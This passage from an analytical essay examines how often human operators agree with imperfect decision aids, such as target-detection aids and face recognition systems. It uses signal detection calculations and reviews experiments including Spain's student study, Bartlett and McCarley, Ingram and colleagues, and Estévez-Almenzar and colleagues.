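Military training might matter as well. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with members of the public of similar age and education. Everyone identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think their training in warfare and AI may be the reason, but say they cannot prove it. If they are right, Spain's undergraduates may have deferred to the aid more than a trained analyst would. However, the cadets were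 also answering a survey, for a bonus of 0.1% of their course marks.

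## How often should an operator agree with an imperfect aid?

The matching standard is right for an operator who can spot all the aid's errors, but researchers sometimes apply it more widely. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) had 90 people decide whether a probe should land on Mars, with recommendations from an AI that was right 60% of the time. They write that people would ideally agree with this AI only 60% of the time, and apply the standard even to the decisions participants made before seeing its recommendation.

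If the AI is right in 60% of cases, a participant who always decides correctly will agree with it 60% of the time. But a participant who agrees with it at random 60% of the time will be right in only 52% of cases, while one who accepts every recommendation will be right in 60%. Srivastava and colleagues use a stricter standard for final decisions, under which a participant should agree whenever the AI is right and never when it is wrong. Both standards describe someone who can tell the AI's errors from its correct answers, and many operators can't.

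### An operator who sees nothing

Suppose the analyst with the 75% message has an image so noisy that it shows nothing. The best policy is then to always choose the more likely answer, as in the guessing tasks. Agreeing with 75% of the messages gives 62.5% correct answers, agreeing with 82% gives 66%, and agreeing with all of them gives 75%.

Overmatching is a mistake when the "target" message is right only 25% of the time. The same analyst should then never answer "target", because that policy is right 75% of the time and matching is right 62.5% of the time. Spain's students answered "target" to 41% of these messages when they had the expert aid and a poor image. Someone who saw nothing in the image and answered "target" that often would be right only 54.5% of the time.

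Operators may do worse still if they lose time considering advice that they then reject. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013) gives the example of an aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time alone. After rejecting advice, the user has less time for the problem and is right only 40% of the time. A user who accepts half the advice at random is right 55% of the time, which is worse than the aid or the user alone.

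Some ability to tell good advice from bad helps, but the user needs considerable ability to do better than by accepting everything. If the user accepts 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, the share of correct answers rises to 66%, still below the 70% from accepting everything. On these figures, selective acceptance matches or beats accepting everything only if the user accepts at least 78% of the good advice and rejects at least 78% of the bad.

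Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) would also have done better by always accepting the advice. They received AI advice in one of four formats, and it was right 75% of the time. Depending on the format, they accepted correct advice or overrode wrong advice in only 61.8 to 66.9% of trials. The format changed how often people followed the advice but not how well they told correct advice from wrong advice.

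Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They describe users who accept all of an accurate system's decisions as merely complying. Their view is a reasonable objection to paying an operator who accepts everything, since that operator adds nothing to the aid. But it's poor advice for an operator who can't tell good outputs from bad ones, because rejecting a few would only add errors.

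### Combining the message with the operator's own evidence

Most operators can see something in the image, so their best agreement rate depends on how to weigh that evidence against the aid's message. The calculation needs three quantities. The first is the aid's accuracy, p, which is the probability of a target given the message alone. The second is the likelihood ratio, L, which is how many times more probable the operator's own evidence would be with a target than without one. The third is how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss.

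By Bayes' rule, the odds of a target after both the message and the image are L × p/(1 − p), provided that the operator's evidence is independent of the aid's errors. If the resulting probability of a target is q, answering "target" has an expected cost of (1 − q) times the cost of a false alarm. Answering "no target" has an expected cost of q times the cost of a miss. The operator should therefore answer "target" when

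L × p/(1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives an equivalent rule with a separate payoff for each of the four outcomes. The cost of a false alarm is the difference between its payoff and that of a correct rejection, and the cost of a miss is the difference between its payoff and that of a hit. For an aid with two outputs, the rule gives two response criteria. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the operator should be more willing to report a target when the aid has reported one, and less willing when it has not.

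If misses and false alarms are equally bad and the message means a 75% chance of a target, p/(1 − p) is 3. The analyst should therefore answer "target" unless the image favours "no target" by more than three to one. How often that happens depends on the analyst's sensitivity. In the usual model, evidence from images with and without a target follows two normal curves of equal width, whose centres are d' standard deviations apart. The ideal criterion c is −ln 3 divided by d'.

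If d' is 1, the ideal criterion is −1.10, which is 1.60 standard deviations below the centre of the curve for images with a target and 0.60 below the centre of the curve for empty images. So 94.5% of the images with a target exceed it, as do 72.5% of the empty ones. Out of 100 images with the 75% message, the analyst answers "target" to about 71 of the 75 that contain one and 18 of the 25 that don't, an agreement rate of 89%. The analyst is right about those 71 images and the remaining 7 empty ones, or 78% of the total.

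The same steps give the other rows:

| Sensitivity (d') | Ideal criterion (c) | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Ideal agreement rate | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always "target" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 0.5 | −2.20 | 99% | 97% | 99% | 75% |
| 1 | −1.10 | 95% | 73% | 89% | 78% |
| 2 | −0.55 | 94% | 33% | 79% | 87% |
| 3 | −0.37 | 97% | 13% | 76% | 94% |

Even an ideal operator overmatches a message that is right 75% of the time, and does so more as the image gets worse, because a faint impression that there's no target seldom outweighs three-to-one odds. The ideal agreement rate comes close to the aid's accuracy only when sensitivity is very high. An analyst with a d' of 1 who agreed with exactly 75% of the messages would be right just over 75% of the time, hardly more often than someone who accepted every message without looking.

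For a message with 25% confidence, the pattern reverses, and the ideal share of "target" answers is always below the true target rate. It is zero for an analyst who cannot tell targets from non-targets (a d' of 0), 11% at a d' of 1 and 24% at a d' of 3. For a 50% message, the ideal share is 50% for any analyst who can tell them apart at all, and every share does equally well for one who cannot.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* builds a more general measure on the same idea. Its benchmark is a rational decision-maker who knows the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and chooses the answer with the higher expected payoff. The appropriate level of reliance is how often this decision-maker chooses the AI's answer when the two answers differ.

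Counting only the cases where the analyst would have disagreed with the aid changes the numbers a good deal. Without an aid, an analyst with a d' of 1 and a neutral criterion would answer "target" to 60 of 100 images that carry the 75% message, and so would disagree with the aid on 40. To reach the ideal agreement rate of 89%, the analyst has to adopt the aid's answer in about 73% of those disagreements. The same behaviour is therefore 14 points above the aid's accuracy when all images are counted and 2 points below it when only disagreements are counted. A study that reports only how often people adopt an AI's answer when they would have disagreed with it can't show whether they overmatch it.

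### What Spain's students could have scored

Spain's points system, which penalized misses and false alarms equally, makes it possible to calculate how many points the students lost by agreeing with the aid as often as they did. The instructions describe a session of 96 images, half the total, so the following figures assume that each student started with 100 points for the clear images and again with 100 for the poor ones.

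On poor images, a student who saw nothing could still have gained 12 points by always answering "target" to the 24 messages with 75% confidence, which is right 18 times and wrong 6 times. Never answering "target" to the 24 messages with 25% confidence would have gained another 12. The 50% messages and the images without a message yield nothing on average, whatever the student answers. The total would have been 124 points, while Spain's students averaged 109.

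This shortfall came from the messages at 25% confidence, not from overmatching the 75% messages. If the students with the expert aid saw nothing, answering "target" to 41% of the messages at 25% confidence would have gained them an average of 2.2 points out of a possible 12. Answering "target" to 82% of the messages at 75% confidence would have gained them 7.7 points, compared with 6 for matching. Their 64% rate at 50% confidence would not have changed their average score.

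Repeating the calculation for the novice aid and averaging the result with these figures gives a predicted score of 109.5 for students who saw nothing. The actual average was 108.9. The close match suggests that the assumption about the starting score is correct and that the students could see almost nothing in these images.

On clear images, the students could see a little. An ideal operator with a d' of 0.64, the students' average at 50% confidence, would have agreed with about 96% of the 75% messages and finished with about 136 points. The students agreed with 68 to 73% of those messages and finished with 127 points.

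So at 75% confidence, even the students who overmatched agreed too rarely. This is partly excusable, because the instructions had not told them how often these messages were right. They were right to agree with the 75% messages more often when the image was poor. But the calculation doesn't justify agreeing more with the expert aid than with the novice one, which was equally accurate.

### When is overmatching a mistake?

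Spain's experiment was forgiving because a false alarm carried no greater penalty than a miss and the aid was as accurate on poor images as on clear ones. Either condition may fail to hold outside the laboratory.

For an operator who sees nothing, L is 1, so a 75% message justifies a "target" answer only if a false alarm is less than three times as bad as a miss. If it is four times as bad, then over 100 messages, always answering "target" does as much harm as 100 misses, answering "target" 82% of the time does as much as about 96, matching does as much as about 94, and never answering "target" does as much as 75. Overmatching is then worse than matching, and both are worse than never answering "target". A soldier who would fire on whatever the aid flags may well be in this position, because a false alarm could kill someone on the same side.

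An operator who can see something should also agree less as false alarms become more costly. These are the ideal agreement rates for a 75% message:

| Cost of a false alarm | d' = 0 | d' = 1 | d' = 2 | d' = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a miss | 100% | 89% | 79% | 76% |
| Twice a miss | 100% | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| Three times a miss | any rate | 60% | 67% | 72% |
| Six times a miss | 0% | 35% | 58% | 68% |

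A worse image is a reason to agree more in the top row but less in the bottom row, where the operator needs strong evidence before risking a false alarm and a poor image rarely provides it. A habit of agreeing more readily whenever the image is poor therefore suits Spain's points system but could be dangerous elsewhere.

The aid may also be less accurate on the images the operator finds hard. Suppose an aid's "target" messages are right 90% of the time on clear images and 60% of the time on poor ones. If four in five messages come with clear images, the aid's overall accuracy is 84%, which may be the only figure the operator has. An operator who agrees with 84% of the messages on each kind of image undermatches by 6 points on clear images and overmatches by 24 points on poor ones.

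If costs are equal and the operator can see nothing in the images, a message that is right 60% of the time is still worth following every time. Following every message becomes a mistake if the operator can see something on the poor images. With a d' of 1, the ideal agreement rate for a 60% message is 68%, and the operator is right 71% of the time. An operator who uses the same rule but believes the 84% figure will agree with 94% of the messages and be right only 64% of the time. The wrong figure also distorts how the operator weighs costs. At 84% accuracy, an operator who sees nothing should follow the message unless a false alarm costs more than 5.25 times as much as a miss, but at 60% the limit is only 1.5 times.

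When the operator and the aid tend to make the same errors, the operator can make a subtler mistake, which is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the aid's message favours "target" by three to one, and so does the operator's own impression of the image. If the two are independent, the odds of a target are nine to one. But if both come from the same tank-shaped shadow, the impression adds nothing and the odds are still three to one. If false alarms and misses are equally bad, the operator should answer "target" either way. But if a false alarm is five times as bad as a miss, the operator should answer "target" only when the odds are above five to one, and counting the shadow twice leads to the wrong answer.

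*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this double-counting mathematically. In its model, a person adds the AI's evidence to their own and may not notice how much of it they already had. If they give the AI's evidence full weight and already had more than half of it, a weak enough AI makes them less accurate than they would be without it.

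The loss can be small. In one case that follows from their formulas, the person is right 76% of the time alone, the AI is right 67% of the time, and 90% of the AI's evidence is already familiar to the person. If the person adds the AI's evidence to their own as if the two were separate, their accuracy falls to 75%. Even ideal weights would raise it only about a tenth of a percentage point above 76%.

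People and AI systems share errors to some extent. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared an AI model's answers with those of groups of three people. The groups were right 62.5% of the time and the model 65.3%, and their errors had a correlation of 0.41. At least one of the two was right on about 78% of the items, compared with about 87% if their errors had been unrelated. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives the conditions this correlation must meet for a person and a model together to beat either one alone, and finds that current models do not naturally meet them on a range of forecasting benchmarks.

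### How people compare with the ideal

When an aid is good, people usually agree with it too rarely. In their 2017 experiments, Bartlett and McCarley asked 113 people whether patterns of coloured dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. An aid gave its judgment first, and participants knew that it was right 93% of the time. People were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid, so they would have done better by always copying it. Ideal use of the aid would have made them right about 95% of the time.

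Participants moved their criterion in the direction of the aid's judgment, but only about half as far as they should have. After an "orange" judgment, their average criterion was −0.54, compared with an ideal of −1.19. For someone with a d' of 2, roughly the participants' level, these criteria correspond to agreement rates of about 90% and 96%. The ideal rate is again higher than the aid's accuracy, while the estimated actual rate is slightly lower.

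Two variations made little difference. In two of the three experiments, the aid also displayed a number for the strength of its evidence, which participants seem to have ignored. In one, participants won or lost five points with each answer. Their sensitivity with the aid was closest to that of a model in which people defer to the aid at random 93% of the time, a form of probability matching. But their criterion shifts did not fit that model, and Bartlett and McCarley think it more likely that people weighed the aid's judgment along with their own and gave the aid too little weight.

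This habit does less harm with a worse aid. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were right 60, 85 or 96% of the time. Only the two better aids improved people's ability to tell the cases apart, yet people came closest to ideal use with the 60% aid. The ideal shift of criterion is small with a weak aid, and people tend to make small shifts.

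Meyer and Kuchar define overtrust and undertrust in terms of these shifts. They divide the gap between the operator's criteria with and without an alert, measured on a logarithmic scale, by the ideal gap. A ratio above 1 is overtrust and one below 1 is undertrust. As the ratio rises, the operator's performance approaches that of the aid alone, and as it falls towards zero, performance approaches that of the operator without the aid.

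Which error is worse therefore depends on whether the operator or the aid is the better detector. Suppose that half of all cases contain a target and that the operator has a d' of 1, and so is right 69% of the time when working alone. With an aid whose d' is 0.5, the best possible combination is right about 71% of the time, and complete deference lowers this to 60%. With an aid whose d' is 2, the best combination is right about 85% of the time. Complete deference lowers this by only about 1 point, whereas ignoring the aid lowers it by 16.

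In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people gave too little weight to good aids and too much to those with little or no value. In one simulated production task, participants kept responding to a warning light that had no relation to the state of the system. People also underuse accurate face recognition aids. Harmful overmatching is therefore most likely with poor aids, although designers tend to worry about excessive trust in good ones.

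Kong and colleagues found undertrust among 315 online workers who answered multiple-choice questions before and after consulting an AI model. The workers gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the ideal weight. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, they took its answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that took it 92% of the time would have raised their accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, close to the model's own 88.4%. With a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, the simulated rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the workers. Kong and colleagues put this down to the workers' ability to read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do.

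People can also agree with an aid too often without doing much worse for it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. They agreed with the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but correcting the rate alone would have improved their performance very little. Most of their shortfall came from agreeing with it on the wrong questions.

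## Why would a poor image make people agree more?

Spain's students answered "target" more often when the images were poor, and overmatched most when they also believed they had an expert aid. There are at least four possible reasons. People who see less have less evidence of their own to weigh against the aid's message. They are also less likely to notice its mistakes. They may judge the message by the aid's reputation, which is Spain's own explanation. Some of the students also seem to have misread a low confidence figure as a sign that the aid was bad. The reason matters because agreeing more for lack of evidence is often sensible, but agreeing more because of a flattering description is sensible only if the description is true.

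### Less evidence of their own

An operator who can see little should give more weight to an accurate message, as the earlier calculations showed. If Spain's students did this, "target" answers should have become more common after a 75% message and less common after a 25% message, whichever aid they had. This could have happened without any change in their trust in the aid.

In fact, "target" answers became slightly more common after the 25% messages too. But the share of "target" answers depends both on how much weight students give the message and on how ready they are to report targets in general. The response criterion helps to separate the two. A general readiness to report targets lowers the criterion after every message, while giving the message more weight widens the gap between the criteria at 25% and 75% confidence. Spain's table of means gives these gaps, in standard deviations:

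| Aid | Clear images | Poor images |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.87 | 1.20 |
| Novice | 0.77 | 1.05 |

The gap grew by more than a third for each aid, so the students apparently gave the number more weight when they saw less, whatever they had read about the aid. This measure is rough, and Spain did not test it. The dissertation's text also implies smaller gaps for the expert aid (0.73 and 0.96). On both kinds of image, the students gave the number far too little weight. The ideal gap is about 3.4 for someone with a d' of 0.64, and larger for anyone who sees less.

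Yeh and Wickens (2001), in *Display signaling in augmented reality*, found something similar with 16 military personnel, who piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets. The display cued some of the targets, and the cues were either always right or right 75% of the time. When the cues were reliable, participants relied on them more in the more realistic of two versions of the terrain. Yeh (2000) reported in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* that realism had no direct effect on trust and mattered because it made the targets harder to see.

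This result is good evidence that people rely on an aid more when they see less, even if they don't trust it more. The reliable cues were always right, so unnoticed mistakes can't explain the result. It also isn't an example of overmatching, because nobody can agree with an aid more than 100% of the time. The cues also drew participants' attention away from targets they weren't expecting.

### Blurred photographs and a real classifier

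The results of Ingram and colleagues seem at first to contradict this explanation. Their 74 participants each judged 160 labels from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The labels were right for half of the clear photographs and half of the cropped and blurred ones. Participants could keep a label, replace it with their own, or write "No" or "Don't know" if they thought it was wrong but had no better one.

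| | Clear photographs | Cropped and blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 87% | 60% |
| Wrong labels accepted | 7% | 31% |
| All labels accepted | 47% | 46% |
| Labels judged correctly | 90% | 64% |

Blurring made people much worse at telling correct labels from wrong ones, but had no significant effect on how often they agreed with the classifier. They accepted more of its mistakes and fewer of its correct labels, and the two changes almost cancelled out. With both blurred and unblurred photographs, they agreed with the classifier less often than it was right, by three or four points.

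This is roughly what the lack of evidence should produce when an aid is right half the time. A poor view of the image is a reason to agree more often only if the aid is more likely to be right than wrong. The participants seem to have had a fair idea of how accurate the classifier was. They rated how accurately each label described its photograph from 0 to 100, and their average rating was between 48 and 50 with every version of the display.

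The comparison with Spain's task isn't exact, because a photograph can have many possible labels. A label that is right half the time is far better than most people could guess from a blurred photograph. If the experiment had rewarded participants for naming the object, they would have had good reason to keep more labels on the blurred photographs. Participants also found the blurred photographs with wrong labels less familiar than those with correct labels, even before they saw the labels, so some of the difference between the 60% and the 31% may come from the choice of photographs.

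Ingram and colleagues also cite an experiment by Schwark and colleagues (2010), in which people accepted an automated aid's advice more often when a letter was harder to detect. So difficulty can raise agreement, but an experiment with an aid that is right half the time is poorly suited to detecting the effect.

### Mistakes that go unnoticed

An operator who can't tell whether a target is there often can't tell when the aid is wrong. People might therefore lose trust in an aid on clear images, where its mistakes are obvious, but keep trusting it on poor ones. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested a version of this idea with a target detection aid. In their first study, the aid missed targets on easy trials for some participants and on difficult trials for others. Spain reports that mistakes on tasks people find easy did more damage to trust.

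Maltz and Shinar (2003) varied image quality in a simulated target search with imperfect automated cues. The cues improved performance on hard images and made it worse on easy ones. Maltz and Shinar thought the cues had added to participants' workload. Spain suggests instead that the cues' mistakes were so obvious on easy images that participants stopped trusting the cues and ignored them. But people who ignore an aid should do about as well as they would without it. Added workload or a tendency to follow some of the wrong cues would explain the loss better. The benefit on hard images could simply mean that cues help most when people can see least. Maltz and Shinar didn't measure trust, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the mistakes had damaged it.

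Some of Spain's results fit the idea of unnoticed mistakes. On clear images, average trust in the 75% messages was 3.2 out of 5 in the first two sessions and then fell to 3.0, and agreement with those messages fell at the same time. Poor images showed no such reliable pattern. If agreement on poor images stayed close to its average of about 80% throughout, the late fall on clear images accounts for a little under half of the nine-point difference in agreement between clear and poor images.

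However, students could work out from the feedback after each answer whether there had been a target, even if they had seen only noise. They also estimated the aid's reliability after each half of the experiment. If poor images had hidden the aid's mistakes, these estimates should have been higher after the half with poor images, but Spain found no reliable difference.

A poor image also makes it harder to tell when the aid is right. Participants in the classifier experiment rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each label. Blurring raised average trust after a wrong label from 24 to 36, but lowered it after a correct label from 72 to 51. Since half of the labels were right, average trust was about four points lower on the blurred photographs. Ingram and colleagues describe a similar result from Merritt and colleagues (2013), whose participants trusted an automated baggage scanner most when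 it was obviously good, least when it was obviously poor, and somewhere in between when cluttered bags made its performance hard to judge.

Poor images may therefore protect the reputation of bad aids more than that of good ones. An aid that is right 75% of the time has three successes for every mistake, and a poor image can hide both the successes and the mistakes. Hiding both would improve people's opinion of the aid only if a mistake counted for much more than a success.

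### The aid's reputation

Spain thinks students used the expert description to reduce their uncertainty when they couldn't make out the image. This explanation comes from the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, in which "elaboration" means thinking a message through. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) explains that the quality of the arguments plays an important part in the model. People who are motivated and feel able to assess a message take the central route and examine its content. People who are less motivated or less confident take the peripheral route and go by surface cues, such as whether the source is supposed to be an expert.

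Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, applied the model to computer advice. Participants read three law cases, along with a lawyer's notes, which contained the right answer, and advice from an expert system, which was always wrong. Of the 71 participants, 36 agreed with the system every time. These 36 reported less mental effort, remembered less and thought the cases were easier than did the 35 who disagreed at least once. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and simply trusted the system.

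Those 36 people overmatched as much as possible, since they accepted all the advice of an aid that was never right. Their agreement was clearly a mistake, because the notes in front of them would have corrected it. But the experiment doesn't establish that low effort caused the agreement. Dijkstra grouped participants by their own answers, and someone who found the cases easy might have both studied them less and seen no reason to object. Spain also points out that the experiment didn't include a less expert system for comparison.

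Separate evidence indicates that the label alone changes how people see advice. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (1998), 84 participants considered expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. This is a difference in opinion, and it doesn't show that people follow advice from expert systems more often.

Dijkstra's participants who always agreed thought the cases were easy and could have checked the advice, but apparently didn't. Spain's students found targets harder to detect on the poor images and had nothing to check. The model covers both groups because people may take the peripheral route when they lack either motivation or ability, but only Dijkstra's group could have done much better by trying harder.

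The best evidence in Spain's experiment that the aid's reputation affected answers comes from poor images shown with a message of 50% confidence. On these, users of the expert aid answered "target" 13 percentage points more often than users of the novice aid. A confidence of 50% is no reason to favor either answer, but every message also included a statement that a target could be present, and students may have found this more convincing when it came from the expert aid.

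Two other results fit less well. The confidence figure was the only part of the message that students could weigh, so if poor images had made them stop weighing its content, the gap between their criteria should have shrunk, but it grew. A bad reputation is also a surface cue, so students who relied on it should have agreed less with the novice aid when the images were poor. But averaged over the three kinds of message, "target" answers rose by about seven points with the novice aid, compared with about nine with the expert aid.

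The confidence figure could itself have been a surface cue, which would fit Spain's explanation. Spain cites an experiment by Sniezek and Van Swol (2001) in which people were more inclined to trust and follow an expert adviser who seemed confident. Students may likewise have followed the 75% messages because they sounded confident, rather than because they had thought about the odds. But this interpretation makes the two routes hard to distinguish with an aid that gives no arguments.

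The classifier experiment provides a weak test of the same idea. Ingram and colleagues also measured how inclined each participant was to trust machines in general. If people fall back on general impressions when they can't see, this inclination should matter most on blurred photographs. It was slightly more strongly related to trust on blurred photographs than on clear ones. But its correlation with accepting correct labels was weaker on blurred photographs (0.10 against 0.15), and it had almost no correlation with accepting wrong labels on either. The test is weak because a general attitude to machines isn't the same as the reputation of one aid, and the researchers gave the classifier no special reputation.

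A good reputation can also count against an aid that makes many mistakes. In the luggage-screening experiment by Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), which Spain reviews, people thought an expert aid was more reliable than a novice one when both were right 90% of the time, but less reliable when both were right 70% of the time. They seem to have judged the expert aid's mistakes more harshly. Poor images could therefore help an expert aid in particular by hiding its mistakes, although the feedback in Spain's experiment should have limited this effect.

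### Misreading "25% confident"

Spain's aid used "25% confident" to mean that a target was unlikely. Many students wrote that they took it to mean the aid performed poorly. Someone who reads it this way will ignore the message and rely on the image. If the image shows nothing, they have to guess, so "target" answers should rise from 25% towards 50%. "Target" answers did rise somewhat on poor images with both aids.

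The display made this mistake easy to make. It announced a possible target every time and showed the confidence as a bar coloured red at 75%, orange at 50% and yellow at 25%, all colours that suggest some degree of warning. The students had also read that the figure reflected how well the image matched a template in the aid's database, so a low figure could easily look like a failed search. Spain cites research by Yates and colleagues (1998) suggesting that people are bad at interpreting confidence figures below 50%.

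But the students' answers followed the lower figures, so they can't all have ignored them. Some may have ignored them while others used them correctly. Spain also compares the result to a bias in how people estimate unlikely events. A student who understood the message but treated a 25% chance as 35% or 40% would give similar answers.

Misreading could account for some of the excess "target" answers at 25% confidence. It can't explain why people overmatched the expert aid at 75%, because students would answer "target" whether they took high confidence to mean a good aid or a likely target.

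### Separating evidence from reputation

Unnoticed mistakes and misread confidence are therefore unlikely to be the main reasons Spain's students overmatched the expert aid on poor images. The effects of lack of evidence and the aid's reputation are harder to separate, because the students didn't know at the start how accurate their aid was. Someone who reads that an aid sets the standard for military systems has some reason to expect it to be right more often. If they weigh evidence properly, they will then agree with it more, especially on poor images, where they can see less for themselves.

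The students' estimates of reliability fit this account. They put the expert aid's reliability at 57% on average and the novice aid's at 50%, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06). So the students may have agreed more with the expert aid because they reasoned sensibly from a false description, not because they had stopped thinking about the message.

An experiment could separate these explanations by independently varying the aid's reputation, its true accuracy and the image quality. Suppose an aid displays either "target" or "no target", and half the images contain a target. The aid is right 90% of the time for some participants and 60% for others, regardless of which message it displays or how clear the image is. Half of each group reads that the aid is an expert system, and the other half that it is a novice one. Everyone practises with feedback,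 learns the aid's exact accuracy and then judges both clear and poor images, with equal penalties for misses and false alarms.

If participants have a d' of 2 on clear images and 1 on poor ones, these are the ideal agreement rates for both messages and both descriptions:

| Aid accuracy | Clear images | Poor images |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 60% | 62% | 68% |

If people agree more only because they see less, their answers should follow this pattern, though probably in a weaker form, since people tend to give good aids too little weight. On poor images, they should agree more with both "target" and "no target" messages, and the aid's description should make no difference. If they instead rely on the aid's reputation, the description should matter more on poor images, even though everyone knows how accurate the aid is. Users who had read that the 60% aid was an expert system might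 then agree with it well over 68% of the time, while users who had read that the 90% aid was a novice one would reject many messages they should accept.

The "no target" messages would also show whether the expert description only makes people readier to report targets, which Spain's design could not.

The experiment should also include participants who read a description but never learn the accuracy figure or receive feedback. If the description affects the answers of this group alone, people are using reputation as a substitute for the accuracy figure and will set it aside once they know the figure. If it also affects people who know the figure, telling operators how accurate an aid is won't be enough to stop them overmatching it.

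## Do people overmatch present-day AI aids?

People usually undermatch good AI aids and overmatch bad ones, and they have the most trouble telling good from bad when the task is hard. Most of the recent evidence comes from face matching, in which a person decides whether two photographs show the same face. Passport officers do this every day, and many face recognition systems now do it better than most people.

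Face matching experiments seldom report how often people agreed with the aid. But when there are only two possible answers, accuracy gives a good estimate of the agreement rate, because anyone who agrees with the aid is right when it is right and wrong when it is wrong. If an aid is right 95% of the time, the agreement rate is within five points of the person's accuracy. If it is right 5% of the time, the agreement rate is within five points of the person's error rate. The agreement rates for face matching below come from this calculation.

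### A machine that was nearly always wrong

In *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) tested 320 people online, 20 in each condition. For each of 30 pairs of faces, participants judged whether both faces belonged to the same person, answering "no", "probably not", "probably yes" or "yes". Most participants then saw a machine's answer and its similarity score, and could change their own answer.

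The machine combined two real face recognition models and was right more than 95% of the time. To make less accurate versions, the researchers reversed the similarity score for some pairs, so that 0.9 became 0.1 and "yes" became "no". The resulting machines were right 95%, 50% or 5% of the time.

Half the participants saw "normal" pairs and half saw "hard" ones. The researchers chose both sets from an earlier test in which three people rated each pair, and the hard pairs had average ratings at or very close to "not sure". "Hard" therefore means that people were unsure, for whatever reason, not that the photographs were noisy like Spain's radar images. The two sets were fairly close in difficulty, since people without a machine got 67% of the normal pairs right and 57% of the hard ones.

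| Pairs | Machine's accuracy | Person's accuracy before advice | Person's accuracy after advice | Agreement rate after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 71% | 80% | 75–85% |
| Hard | 95% | 58% | 65% | 60–70% |
| Normal | 5% | 64% | 61% | 34–44% |
| Hard | 5% | 54% | 38% | 57–67% |

On hard pairs, people agreed with the good machine and the bad one about equally often, although the good one was right 19 times as often. They undermatched the good machine by at least 25 percentage points and overmatched the bad one by at least 52.

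Much of the agreement in that second figure would have occurred without the advice. People who get 46% of the pairs wrong on their own will agree about 46% of the time with a machine that is nearly always wrong, even if they ignore it. The advice added about 16 percentage points of agreement on hard pairs and 3 on normal ones.

People with hard pairs lost more from bad advice and gained less from good advice than people with normal pairs. With the bad machine, people lost about 30% of their right answers on hard pairs but only 5% on normal ones. With the good machine, they fixed about 17% of their wrong answers on hard pairs and 31% on normal ones.

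Participants apparently got no feedback on their answers, so their best clue to a machine's quality was how often it disagreed with them. This clue was strong on normal pairs, where people's first answers differed from the good machine's on about 9 of the 30 pairs and from the bad machine's on about 19. On hard pairs the numbers were about 13 and 16, a difference few people would notice.

People's later ratings fit this account. Those who had seen normal pairs rated the machine as more useful the more accurate it was, while those who had seen hard pairs rated good and bad machines as about equally useful. Unnoticed mistakes are probably the main explanation for the overmatching here, though they were an unlikely one in Spain's experiment, where students had feedback after every answer.

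The direction of the mistakes may also have mattered. In both sets, 24 of the 30 pairs showed the same person, so most of the bad machine's mistakes were "no" answers to two photographs of one face. The researchers picked the most difficult of these pairs by hand for the hard set, and presumably many of them looked like two different people. For those pairs, the bad machine's wrong "no" would fit what participants saw, and the good machine's correct "yes" would contradict it. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues propose instead that people projected their own difficulty onto the machine.

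Agreeing with the faulty face recognition software did a lot of damage, but it was reasonable for someone who expected such software to work and couldn't tell that this program didn't.

An aid can also influence people without changing their accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone can miss the influence. On hard pairs, people moved their answers towards the 50% machine's suggestions in 23% of cases, compared with 15% for the good machine. Yet the 50% machine barely changed their accuracy, from 55% to 56%, because its good and bad advice cancelled out.

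The 16-point drop in accuracy comes from 20 people whose scores varied widely, and the researchers report no significance test for it. The aid was also wrong 95% of the time, and no one would knowingly deploy such a machine. The experiment is better evidence that people can fail to notice a bad aid than that aids in actual use mislead them this often.

The pattern doesn't seem to depend on images. *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios* (Estévez Almenzar, 2025) reports that inaccurate systems disproportionately influenced people's decisions in hard cases, both when matching faces and when predicting whether prisoners would reoffend. In the reoffending task, people read a list of 23 items about each prisoner. This is the doctoral thesis of the face matching study's lead author, so it extends that work rather than independently replicating it.

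### Good advice that people overrule

People mostly agree with a good aid less often than it is right. In five experiments from *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), people judged 84 pairs of faces on their own and then 84 more with a face recognition system's decision already on the screen. Half of the pairs showed the same person. The instructions asked participants to correct the system when they thought it was wrong, and in most of the experiments participants were also told its exact accuracy.

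| Aid's accuracy | What participants knew | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with aid | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Its accuracy | 75% | 83% | 81–86% |
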